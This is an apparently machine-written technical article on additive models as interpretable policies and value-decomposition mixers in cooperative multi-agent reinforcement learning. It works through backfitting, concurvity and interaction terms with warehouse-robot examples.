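# Additive models as interpretable policies for multi-agent systems: what they reveal and what missing interaction terms hide

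## Additive models and teams of learning agents

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input. Because each contribution depends on a single input, anyone can draw it as a curve and see how that input affects the prediction. Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the class in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986) and used it to find nonlinear effects in breast cancer data, among other datasets. About thirty years later, researchers began using the same kind of sum in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. Some used it because it made learning easier, while others hoped to build agents that people could understand.

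### The additive model

Linear regression gives every input a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani kept the addition and let go of the straight lines. Their model is

$$y = \beta + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the inputs, $\beta$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a function of one input. The current name for $f_j$ is *shape function*. It usually appears as a curve, with the input's value along the bottom and its contribution up the side. Nobody has to choose the form of the curve in advance, because the fitting procedure takes it from the data. Hastie and Tibshirani also centred each function so that it averages zero, which makes the zero line a landmark: above it, the input pushes the prediction up compared with its average effect.

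A sum of curves can fall outside the range of possible outcomes, such as 0 to 1 for a probability. To keep predictions in range, additive models use the sum to predict $g(\mu)$ instead of the mean outcome $\mu$, where the *link function* $g$ is a fixed monotone transformation. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual link is the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns a probability $p$ into log-odds.

Suppose a warehouse robot either fetches a parcel or waits, and an additive model uses the robot's battery charge and distance from the parcel to compute the probability that it fetches. The model's constant is 0.5. At 80% charge the battery curve contributes +1.0, and at 30 metres the distance curve contributes −0.5. The sum is 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the inverse logit converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the charge falls to 20%, the battery curve contributes −1.5 instead,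 so the sum drops to 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the probability to 0.18.

The loss of charge lowers the log-odds by 2.5 at every distance, but the drop in probability varies with distance. At 5 metres, where the distance curve is at +1.5, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.62, a drop of 33 percentage points compared with 55 in the previous case. The curves are additive on the scale of the link function, so a reader who forgets the link will misjudge how much an input matters in a given case.

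*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for drawing biological hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, includes an additive model with ten inputs and no terms that depend on two inputs at once, so ten curves display the entire model. Each curve shows one input's contribution in log-odds, above a histogram of how many training examples take each value. The histograms are useful because a sharp bend in a curve means little where there are very few examples.

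### Agents, teams and values

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment and learns from the results. At each step it receives an *observation*, which may cover only part of the true situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. A policy may select a single action or give each action a probability, and it often uses the whole history of observations. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies that use only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than those that use the history.

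In a cooperative team all agents act at the same time, each on its own observations, and all share one reward. The list of actions they take at a step is the *joint action*. What the team wants is a large total reward over time, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The *joint value* of a joint action $a$, after the agents have seen the histories $h$, is the expected discounted total

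$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \,\middle|\, h, a \right],$$

assuming that the team takes $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards.

A team that had this function could look up the best joint action, but the table is huge. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) uses games with six agents that have three actions each, which gives 729 joint actions, and each additional agent triples that number. Treating the team as one big agent also has what *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful, and the second learns to do nothing because its experiments get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward. If each agent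 instead learns alone from the team reward, it gets rewarded for things its teammates did out of its sight, and it cannot tell that it had no part in them.

*Centralized training with decentralized execution* is the usual compromise between the two. During training, often in a simulator, the learning procedure may use any information, including the full state of the environment, every agent's observations and the joint action. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history and whatever communication the task allows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams and as a design principle that covers many algorithms. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined it.

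One family of these algorithms learns a score $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each agent $i$, based on that agent's own history and action. A function called the *mixer* combines the scores into a learned joint value, $Q_{tot}$. This is called *value decomposition*. Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team's rewards and adjusts all the scores together. After training, the mixer is no longer needed, and each agent takes the action with its own highest score. This works only if the agents' separate choices together form the joint action that $Q_{tot}$ ranks highest, a requirement known as individual-global-max (IGM).

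Amato calls $Q_i$ a utility because training constrains only the combination of the agents' values. Despite the letter $Q$, it does not forecast any agent's reward. If the mixer is a plain sum, adding 5 to all of one agent's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes neither the joint value nor any agent's behaviour. An *agent utility* of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, though the difference between an agent's utilities for two actions does.

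### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Most learned policies are deep neural networks, and people can learn almost nothing from reading their weights. *TREX* (2026), which concerns agents with several objectives, makes the usual distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods of explaining agents. Intrinsic methods restrict the agent to a structure people can follow, such as a decision tree, while post-hoc methods apply a separate technique to an opaque agent after training. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for intrinsic methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations of black boxes prolong bad practice and that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start. Additive models are intrinsically interpretable. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement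 Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, stress that an additive model's curves show each input's contribution exactly, because the model computes its output by adding those contributions.

An explanation fitted to an agent after training can be wrong about what the agent does. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained deep agents on games, recorded their actions in every state they visited over 1,000 episodes, and fitted simple models to imitate them. One game was LunarLander, a simulated moon landing whose inputs are physical quantities such as velocity and angle. For one of the LunarLander agents, a decision tree picked the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states. Logistic regression, an additive model with only linear terms, did so in 73.0%.

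In the same test, the tree earned 45.6% of the original agent's return and the logistic regression earned 198.4%, even though the logistic regression agreed with the original less often. The original was one of the weaker agents in the study, and in the Atari game RoadRunner the trees kept nearly all of the return. The lander result suggests that such copies could also be used in place of the original agent. If the logistic regression controls the lander, its agreement with the old network no longer matters, because its equations are now the policy.

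In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that building interpretability into models scales badly with the number of agents, often reduces performance and misses emergent behaviour. They propose that researchers examine trained networks directly. Their position paper suggests approaches to try but includes no head-to-head comparison, and it concedes that post-hoc methods have produced illusions and that no ground truth exists to check them against. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) also grants that the restrictions that make models interpretable by construction may reduce their accuracy.

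An additive model is interpretable by construction in the sense that its curves accurately describe its own arithmetic, but they may not accurately describe the warehouse. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that quite different sets of curves can predict almost equally well, and they urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use.

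### Three places for the sum

"Additive" can describe very different parts of a multi-agent system. Suppose the warehouse robot, now called robot A, has a partner, robot B. Each robot sees its own battery charge and its distance from a parcel, and chooses whether to fetch the parcel or wait. The team earns reward for deliveries.

The sum can run over the observed features inside one agent's policy. The earlier battery and distance curves are a policy of this type if robot A acts on the probability they produce. Siems and colleagues built one for a supply chain with three stages, where a single agent observes 33 numbers (each stage's stock level and its orders over the last ten steps) and decides how much each stage should reorder. Robot A's curves show how its observations affect its decision, including the charge at which it becomes less likely to fetch. They contain nothing about B's choice.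 If A could observe B's position, the policy would have one more curve, which would still describe only A's behaviour.

Or the sum can run over the agents' actions in the joint value:

$$Q(h,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Sunehag and colleagues used this form to improve learning. Suppose A's term in the present situation is 4 for fetching and 1 for waiting, and B's is 3 for fetching and 2 for waiting. The four joint values follow.

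| | B fetches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A fetches | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| A waits | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Here, a reader can see how much each robot's action is worth to the team. Fetching by A adds 3 and fetching by B adds 1, whatever the other robot does. The reader can't see why A's term is 4, because a neural network computes it from A's history, with no separate curves for battery and distance.

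The third place is the mixer, with the agents' utilities as inputs. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, took the idea from GAMs explicitly. Leaving aside the pair terms that they also include, their joint value is

$$Q_{tot} = f_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i),$$

where $f_0$ is an offset and the weights $\alpha_i$, the agents' credits, depend on the situation. The horizontal axis of such a curve is a robot's score for the action it takes. Let A score fetching at 0.8 and waiting at 0.2, and let A's curve turn these into 4 and 1. Let B score fetching at 0.9 and waiting at 0.1, and let B's curve turn these into 3 and 2. With an offset of zero and both weights at 1, the joint values are the same four numbers as in the table, but the curves now display how strongly the team's value responds to each robot's score. A's curve climbs by 3 over a range of 0.6, B's by only 1 over a range of 0.8. To learn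 which action or which battery reading lies behind a score of 0.8, one has to look elsewhere.

The table came out the same because a curve applied to $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ is still a function of agent $i$'s history and action. Within any one situation, a mixer made only of one-input curves is therefore still a sum with one term per agent. Its weights can shift credit from one situation to the next, but it cannot make the value of A's action depend on what B is doing at that moment. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, note the same limit for a purely additive variant of their mixer.

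Suppose the aisle is narrower, so that two robots fetching at once block each other and the true joint value of that choice is 2 instead of 7. The other three values stay the same. A's fetching is now worth +3 if B waits and −2 if B fetches, so no single number can represent its effect. If we fit a sum to the new table by least squares, with the four joint actions equally common, the term for A puts fetching 0.5 ahead of waiting, the average of +3 and −2. A reader would conclude that A's choice hardly matters. The fitted sum still ranks the right joint action first (A fetches, B waits), so the team would act well even though the terms are misleading. In other cases, the fitted sum can rank the wrong joint action first. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced a more flexible mixer, states that even this mixer cannot perfectly represent a joint value in which one agent's best action depends on what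 the others do at the same step.

The policy curves have a similar gap. A low battery might matter only when the parcel is far away, and separate curves for battery and distance cannot express that on the scale of the link function. In both cases the curves look just as clean as they would if nothing were missing, so the plot does not show the gap. For each of the three sums, we therefore need to ask what its terms show about the agents, what it leaves out, and whether adding terms for pairs of inputs recovers the missing part in a form people can still read.

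## How shape functions are fitted, and when they are unique

The data used to fit an additive model record inputs and outcomes, but not the contribution of each input, which the curves are meant to show. For example, a warehouse log might list a robot's battery charge, its distance from the parcel and the minutes the delivery took, but not how many of those minutes were due to the battery. The fitting procedure has to divide each outcome among the inputs, and some data allow many divisions that predict equally well.

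### Backfitting

With a single input, the task is to draw a smooth curve through a scatterplot, and any procedure that does this is a *smoother*. A running mean replaces each outcome with the average outcome at nearby input values. Running lines fit a short straight line to the same neighbours, which reduces the running mean's bias at the two ends of the data. A cubic smoothing spline is the function $g$ that minimises

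$$\sum_i \left(y_i - g(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \int g''(t)^2\, dt,$$

where the first term measures misfit and the second measures curvature. At $\lambda = 0$ the curve runs through every point, and as $\lambda$ grows it straightens into the least-squares line. Other smoothers have a similar setting, such as the width of the neighbourhood. Statisticians often choose it by cross-validation, which tests the curve on points left out of the fit.

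*Backfitting* uses one-input smoothers to fit a model with many inputs:

1. Set the constant $\beta$ to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. For input $j$, compute the *partial residuals*, the part of each outcome that the constant and the other curves leave unexplained: $r_{ij} = y_i - \beta - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_{ik})$.
3. Smooth the partial residuals against $x_j$. The result is the new $f_j$.
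4. Subtract the average of $f_j$ over the data, so that the curve is centred on zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each input in turn, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

Suppose that $y = x_1 + x_2$ exactly, that both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. Let the smoother be a least-squares straight line, so that each curve is just a slope, and ignore sampling error. Both slopes should be 1. Backfitting first smooths $y$ against $x_1$ alone. Since $x_2$ rises by 0.5 on average when $x_1$ rises by 1, the slope is 1.5. The partial residual for $x_2$ is now $y - 1.5x_1 = x_2 - 0.5x_1$, which has a slope of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ against $x_2$. In the next cycle, the partial residual for $x_1$ is $y - 0.75x_2 = x_1 + 0.25x_2$, and the slope for $x_1$ falls to 1.125. The next two slopes are 0.9375 for $x_2$ and 1.031 for $x_1$.

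Each update multiplies the error in the slope by $-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so a full cycle multiplies it by $\rho^2$. Here $\rho^2$ is a quarter, so the error in the slope for $x_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031 over two cycles.

At a correlation of 0.99, the first cycle gives slopes of 1.99 for $x_1$ and 0.02 for $x_2$. The error in the slopes then shrinks by only 2% per cycle. Getting the slope for $x_1$ within 0.01 of the truth takes another 229 cycles, compared with three more at a correlation of 0.5. But the model already explains 99.5% of the variance of $y$ after the first cycle, so anyone who watched only the prediction error would stop there and report that $x_2$ hardly matters. If the two inputs are identical, the curve for $x_1$ gets a slope of 2 and the curve for $x_2$ stays at zero, however many cycles are run. Starting with $x_2$ would swap the two slopes.

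Hastie and Tibshirani's rule was to stop fitting when the sum of squared residuals no longer falls. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, advise against this because, with most smoothers, that sum can rise on the way to the solution. They track changes in the curves instead.

The running example is a set of 330 ozone measurements with weather data. Smoothing ozone against the height of the temperature inversion alone gives a quite different curve from the one height receives in an additive model that also includes the inversion's temperature. The two inputs are negatively correlated, and height seems to stand in for temperature when temperature is missing. A curve in an additive model therefore depends on which other inputs the model contains.

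### Origins and convergence

In *Projection Pursuit Regression*, Friedman and Stuetzle (1980) use the word "backfitting" for readjusting earlier curves whenever a new one enters the model. Their curves take weighted combinations of the inputs, and an additive model is the special case in which each curve takes one input. In *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, Breiman and Friedman (1982) used the same loop inside a method that also transforms the outcome. They could prove convergence on finite data only for a very restrictive class of smoothers, but in over a thousand runs they saw the method fail to converge once, on what they call a very contrived case.

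Buja and colleagues explained this good record. For many smoothers, including splines with a fixed $\lambda$, smoothing amounts to multiplying the data by a fixed matrix $S_j$. When backfitting has finished, the curves satisfy

$$f_j = S_j\Big(y - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k\Big) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $y$ now stands for the centred outcomes. This is a system of linear equations, and backfitting solves it by the Gauss–Seidel method, a standard technique that solves for one block of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. Buja and colleagues proved that the system has a solution, and that backfitting reaches one from any starting point, if every $S_j$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Roughly, such a smoother may shrink a pattern in the data but never amplifies or inverts it. Cubic smoothing splines meet the condition. Running lines do not, and the paper gives a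 data set of only five points on which backfitting with running lines never settles. *Convergence of the backfitting algorithm for additive models* later gave a simpler and more general proof for curves fitted by penalised least squares.

The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. If there are several, Buja and colleagues show that the order of the inputs and the starting curves determine which one backfitting finds. If two inputs could explain part of the outcome equally well, the first update assigns that part to whichever of their curves comes first, and it stays there.

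The paper also describes a faster version of backfitting. Backfitting is slow on correlated inputs mainly because it takes a long time to get the average slopes right, so the modified algorithm estimates all the straight-line parts together in one multiple regression and uses backfitting only for the curved parts. It would solve the two-slope example in a single step, even at a correlation of 0.99, but it can't help if the inputs are identical.

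### What the sum buys

Smoothing over all the inputs at once, by averaging the outcomes of examples that are close in every input, works poorly when there are many inputs. This problem is known as the *curse of dimensionality*. Friedman and Stuetzle show why it arises. If examples are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, a cubical neighbourhood that holds 10% of them has to cover about 80% of the range of each input, so examples in the same neighbourhood can be far apart.

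An additive model avoids the curse of dimensionality because each smoothing step involves only one input. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that spline estimates of the curves converge at the same rate however many inputs there are. Hamers and Kohler state that, with $n$ examples and curves that have $s$ continuous derivatives, the squared error of a suitable additive fit shrinks like $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, while the best possible rate for $p$ inputs without assuming additivity is $n^{-2s/(2s+p)}$. For $s = 2$ and ten inputs, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many examples in the additive case and about 3,200 times as many in the general case.

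Stone's theorem is about the error relative to the closest additive approximation to the true function. If the true function is additive, this approximation is the function itself. Otherwise, more data bring the fit closer to the approximation, but the distance between the approximation and the true function stays the same. The curves of a badly misspecified additive model can therefore be very stable from one large sample to the next, so their stability does not show that the model is correct.

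### Fitting through a link function

Backfitting as described so far suits outcomes that can take any value. A yes-or-no outcome needs a link function such as the logit, and there the method runs into a difficulty: the log-odds of a single observed "yes" are infinite, so there is nothing to smooth. Hastie and Tibshirani's solution, *local scoring*, replaces each outcome with an adjusted one. Let $\eta$ be the current sum of curves for an example and $\mu$ the probability it implies. For the logit link, the adjusted outcome is

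$$z = \eta + \frac{y - \mu}{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

and the example receives a weight of $\mu(1-\mu)$. The procedure fits an additive model to the $z$ values by weighted backfitting, computes new values of $\eta$ and $\mu$ from the result, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

The warehouse robot at 80% charge and 30 metres had a sum of 1.0 and a 0.73 probability of fetching. If the logged action was to fetch, the adjusted outcome is $1 + 0.27/0.197 \approx 2.37$. If it was to wait, the adjusted outcome is about −2.72. When 73% of such cases are fetches, the adjusted outcomes average 1.0 and the curves do not move. If fetches are more common, the average is higher and the curves move up.

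Hastie and Tibshirani used local scoring to model the five-year survival of 306 breast cancer patients from their age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. The deviance, which is lower for better fits, was 328.75 with three straight lines and 308.22 with three curves. A formula that other statisticians had worked out by hand had a deviance of 302.3 with slightly fewer parameters. It included the product of age and year, which a sum of one-input curves cannot express.

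### Splines, boosted trees and neural networks

For about 25 years, the curves in additive models were mostly splines or similar smooth functions. Their established theory includes standard errors, so a plot can show a band of uncertainty around each curve. But they fit sudden changes poorly. If a robot's software forbids fetching below 15% charge, the true curve jumps at 15%, and a spline will turn that jump into a gradual slope.

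Boosted trees fit abrupt jumps well. Each tree splits the range of one input at a few thresholds and assigns a constant to each piece. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors, so it builds the curve gradually, whereas backfitting refits it from scratch in every cycle. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which tree-based additive models balanced accuracy, faithfulness to patterns in the data and the number of inputs used better than spline-based ones did. Because the fitted curves are step functions, a reader has to judge which jumps are real.

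*Neural additive models* give each input its own small neural network, whose output is that input's contribution. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Neural Additive Models* and trained all the networks together by gradient descent. In their experiments, the models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. They are more flexible than boosted trees because the whole model is differentiable, so it can be a component of a larger system and pass the error signal to whatever lies upstream. Backfitting needs fixed outcomes to smooth, but when an agent learns by trial and error, its targets change as it learns. Neural networks are therefore the natural way to build additive policies and mixers.

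The drawback is that little constrains the curves. Agarwal and colleagues designed a special unit to let the networks follow sharp jumps, but Zhang and colleagues note that these units can fit even pure noise and that ordinary units seem to work better in practice. Most versions also provide no measure of uncertainty, so users train several copies from different random starting weights and compare how much the curves differ.

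### Different curves, same predictions

Disagreement between fits is harmless when their curves differ only by constants that cancel out. For example, raising the battery curve by 2 everywhere and lowering the distance curve by 2 everywhere leaves every prediction the same, just as moving a constant from one agent's utility to another's leaves their sum the same. The centring step rules out such shifts.

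*Concurvity* is a more serious matter. It occurs when some function of one input can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

When such a relation holds, one can add $\Delta h_i$ to the curve for input $i$ and subtract $\Delta h_j$ from the curve for each other input $j$, for any number $\Delta$, and the predictions barely change. Since $h_i can have any shape, this can turn a rising curve into a falling one. Hastie and Tibshirani pointed out in 1986 that the best additive fit is unique as a sum even when its individual curves are not, and they suspected that this might be a worse problem than correlated inputs are in linear regression.

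Concurvity can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example $x_1 = z$ and $x_2 = |z|$, where $z$ follows a normal distribution. These inputs have zero correlation, but $x_2 = |x_1|$. When the outcome is $y = x_2$, a model can use $x_2$ directly, take the absolute value of $x_1$, or mix the two in any proportion. The paper's neural additive model, trained on such data, mixed them, and its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

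A cubic smoothing spline would give a unique fit here. A straight line in $x_2$ fits perfectly and has no curvature, while any use of the absolute value of $x_1$ requires a bend, which is penalized. The spline therefore assigns the whole effect to $x_2$. It would do the same if $x_1$ had produced the outcome and $x_2$ were a by-product, since the data would be identical. The fit is unique because the statistician chose a penalty that favors straight lines.

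Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the competing models use different inputs. They generate seven inputs and an outcome

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise},$$

where $X_5$ is itself $X_3^2$ plus a little noise, so that $X_3^6$ is a good substitute for $X_5^3$. A neural additive model with all seven inputs has a typical test error of 0.521. One that receives only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, the inputs in the formula, has an error of 0.528, and one with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$ has 0.539. The gap between the last two is about as large as the variation between training runs. The curve for $X_6$ appears in both models, but one has a curve for $X_5$ and no $X_3$, and the other has the reverse.

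Both models are at least partly right about what matters, because $X_3$ affects $Y$ through $X_5$. But they have different implications for someone who could intervene. Changing $X_5$ directly would change $Y$, and the model with $X_3$ cannot represent that effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one well-fitting model is enough for people who only want predictable automatic decisions, but that people who want insight into the data should see several good models and use their knowledge of the subject to choose.

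### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose to deal with concurvity during training. They measure how strongly the fitted contributions go together, averaged over all pairs of inputs,

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\,\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\right|,$$

and add $\lambda R_\perp$ to the quantity that training minimises. (This $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new penalty and has nothing to do with the spline's.) If all the pairwise correlations are zero, exact concurvity among the fitted curves is impossible. In the example with $z$ and $|z|$, the penalty brought the correlation between the curves from 0.92 to −0.03.

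Their main test on real data uses house prices in California. The penalty cut $R_\perp$ from around 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the prediction error by about 10%. Without the penalty, the curves for a district's population and number of households were both large and mostly cancelled each other, but with it both were small. A reader of the original plots would have seen two strong opposing effects on house prices, though there was little evidence in the data for either. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, barely changed.

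The researchers trained each version from 60 random starting points and found that the penalty made the inputs' importance more consistent overall. For strongly correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, however, the importance scores fell into two clusters, a sign that different runs had selected different inputs from the pair. The same happened in an artificial test with two identical inputs, where the penalised model relied on one or the other with no systematic preference. Zhang and colleagues' first criticism is that the penalty yields a cleaner set of curves, but which set it yields depends on chance.

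The penalty can also move the curves away from the truth. Take $y = x_1 + x_2$ again, with straight-line curves, a correlation of 0.99 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the value used for the California models. The correct slopes of 1 and 1 fit perfectly but incur a penalty of 0.099. Slopes of 1.99 and 0 have a lower total, with a squared error of 0.02 and no penalty, because a flat curve doesn't correlate with anything. At a correlation of 0.5, dropping $x_2$ would increase the squared error by 0.75 and reduce the penalty by only 0.05, so both inputs stay in the model. The penalty therefore distorts the true slopes most when the data can barely distinguish them from the alternatives.

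The second criticism from Zhang and colleagues is that zero correlation is too weak a requirement. They trained neural additive models on

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

with inputs correlated at 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the correlation between the two curves fell, but the contributions remained dependent in a nonlinear way, and it was still hard to tell what each input did. They suggest penalties that detect any kind of dependence.

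The example is less clear than it looks because the minimum of two inputs is an interaction, which no sum of single-input curves can represent. The example treats the downward slopes of −0.1 as the individual effects. But raising $x_1$ increases the output by 0.9 per unit when $x_1$ is the smaller input and lowers it by 0.1 per unit when it is the larger. These average to +0.4, so an upward curve would be a fair summary. The general point still holds, since correlation measures only linear dependence and the shape functions are meant to capture nonlinear effects.

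### Correlated agents

Agents produce data with strong dependencies because their own behaviour determines what they observe. A warehouse robot that leaves its charger with a full battery usually has a low charge when it is far away. In a supply chain, current stock depends on past orders, and a policy may take both as inputs. Concurvity doesn't make an additive model's curves wrong when the model is itself the policy, but it means training could have produced different curves. Those curves would lead to the same behaviour in the usual situations but different behaviour in rare ones, such as when the robot has a full battery at the far end of the warehouse.

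Teammates' actions also depend on each other. Agents may watch and react to one another, and even agents that never communicate will act similarly if they respond to the same backlog of parcels. Buja and colleagues describe the statistical form of the problem. If two inputs are always both negative or both non-negative, a step function of one exactly cancels a step function of the other, even if the inputs are otherwise only loosely related.

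Suppose robots A and B have learned that exactly one of them should fetch. The log then contains two joint actions, "A fetches, B waits" (value 6) and "A waits, B fetches" (value 4). A sum with one term per robot can match both values in infinitely many ways, three of which are in the table.

| Effect of A fetching | Effect of B fetching | Predicted value if both fetch | Predicted value if both wait |
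|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 7 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

All three fit the log without error. In the first, both robots contribute by fetching; in the last, A's choice has no effect and B should stay put. The log determines only that A's effect exceeds B's by 2.

The first row happens to be correct for the wide aisle. In the narrow aisle, where the true value of both robots fetching is 2, the log would be the same. The additive model would again fit perfectly, and with the terms in the first row it would send both robots into the aisle. Concurvity hides the missing interaction here because the joint actions that would expose it never occur.

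Random exploration helps because it adds steps in which both robots make the same choice. If each robot replaces its choice with a coin flip 10% of the time, and each is otherwise equally likely to be the one that fetches, their choices match in 9.5% of steps. The correlation between their choices weakens from −1 to −0.81. With enough matching steps in the log, the first row is the only additive fit for the wide aisle, and no sum fits all four joint actions in the narrow aisle.

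## Interaction: what a sum of one-input curves cannot express

A sum with one term per robot cannot represent the narrow aisle, where A's fetching adds 3 to the team's value if B waits but subtracts 2 if B fetches. The part the sum leaves out is an *interaction*, and for a table of four values, a single number measures it.

### The mixed difference

Let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be a function of two inputs that each take the value 0 or 1. Its *mixed difference* is

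$$\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This quantity equals $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, the effect of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ minus its effect when $x_2 = 0$. In the aisle example, 1 means fetching and 0 means waiting, with A's action listed first. The wide aisle gives $7 - 6 - 4 + 3 = 0$. The narrow aisle gives $2 - 6 - 4 + 3 = -5$, because the effect of A's fetching drops from +3 when the other agent waits to −2 when it fetches.

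The mixed difference is zero exactly when the table is a sum of one-input terms. If $f = a(x_1) + b(x_2)$, each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the terms cancel. Conversely, if $\Delta = 0$, the other three values determine $f(1,1)$, and the table equals $f(0,0)$ plus a separate effect for each input. When the inputs take many values, the mixed difference must be zero for every pair of values of $x_1$ and every pair of values of $x_2$. For a smooth function, this means $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2 = 0$ everywhere.

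Interaction is different from nonlinearity. The function $x_1^2 + \sin x_2$ is nonlinear but has no interaction. The product $x_1 x_2$ does have an interaction, even though it is linear in each input when the other is fixed. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$. The logarithm splits into $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, so the only interaction is between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

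Correlation between inputs is also distinct from interaction. It depends on how often each combination of inputs occurs, whereas the mixed difference contains no probabilities. Two robots moving in lockstep down a wide aisle have correlated actions, but those actions need not interact. Interaction can also occur without correlation, as when two robots in a narrow aisle choose their actions independently and block each other.

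### The functional ANOVA

The *functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) extends the idea to any number of inputs. It writes a function as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to one term that involves all the inputs:

$$f(X) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(X).$$

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs. In that case the terms have explicit formulas, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, take as their starting point. The first few are

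$$f_\emptyset = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_\emptyset, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_\emptyset.$$

The one-input terms $f_i$ are the *main effects*. Each term with more than one input is the function's average given those inputs, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of them.

For independent inputs, the constant plus the main effects is the additive model with the smallest mean squared error. To see why, let $r$ be the remainder, $f - f_\emptyset - \sum_i f_i$. Fix one input $X_i$ and average over the rest. The average of $f$ is $f_\emptyset + f_i(X_i)$ by definition, and the other main effects average zero because their inputs are independent of $X_i$. So $r$ averages zero at every value of every input, which makes it uncorrelated with any sum of one-input functions. Any other additive model $g$ differs from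 the main-effects model by such a sum, $s$, and its error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(r+s)^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}[s^2],$$

which is larger unless $s$ is zero.

The same reasoning shows that the variances of all the terms add up to the variance of $f$, so no additive model can explain more than the main effects' share. In the narrow aisle, with the four joint actions equally common, the constant is 3.75, A's main effect is ±0.25, B's is ±0.75 and the interaction is ±1.25. With two equally common values per input, the interaction term always has size $|\Delta|/4$. The main effects account for 0.625 of a total variance of 2.1875, so the best additive model explains 29% of the variance in value between joint actions.

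### AND, XOR and parity

Suppose a crate is so heavy that the team earns 1 only if both robots lift it, which is a logical AND. Now suppose a parcel needs exactly one robot, and two get in each other's way, which is an exclusive-or (XOR). The table shows both with their best additive fits, again with all four joint actions equally common.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | AND | Additive fit to AND | XOR | Additive fit to XOR |
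|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

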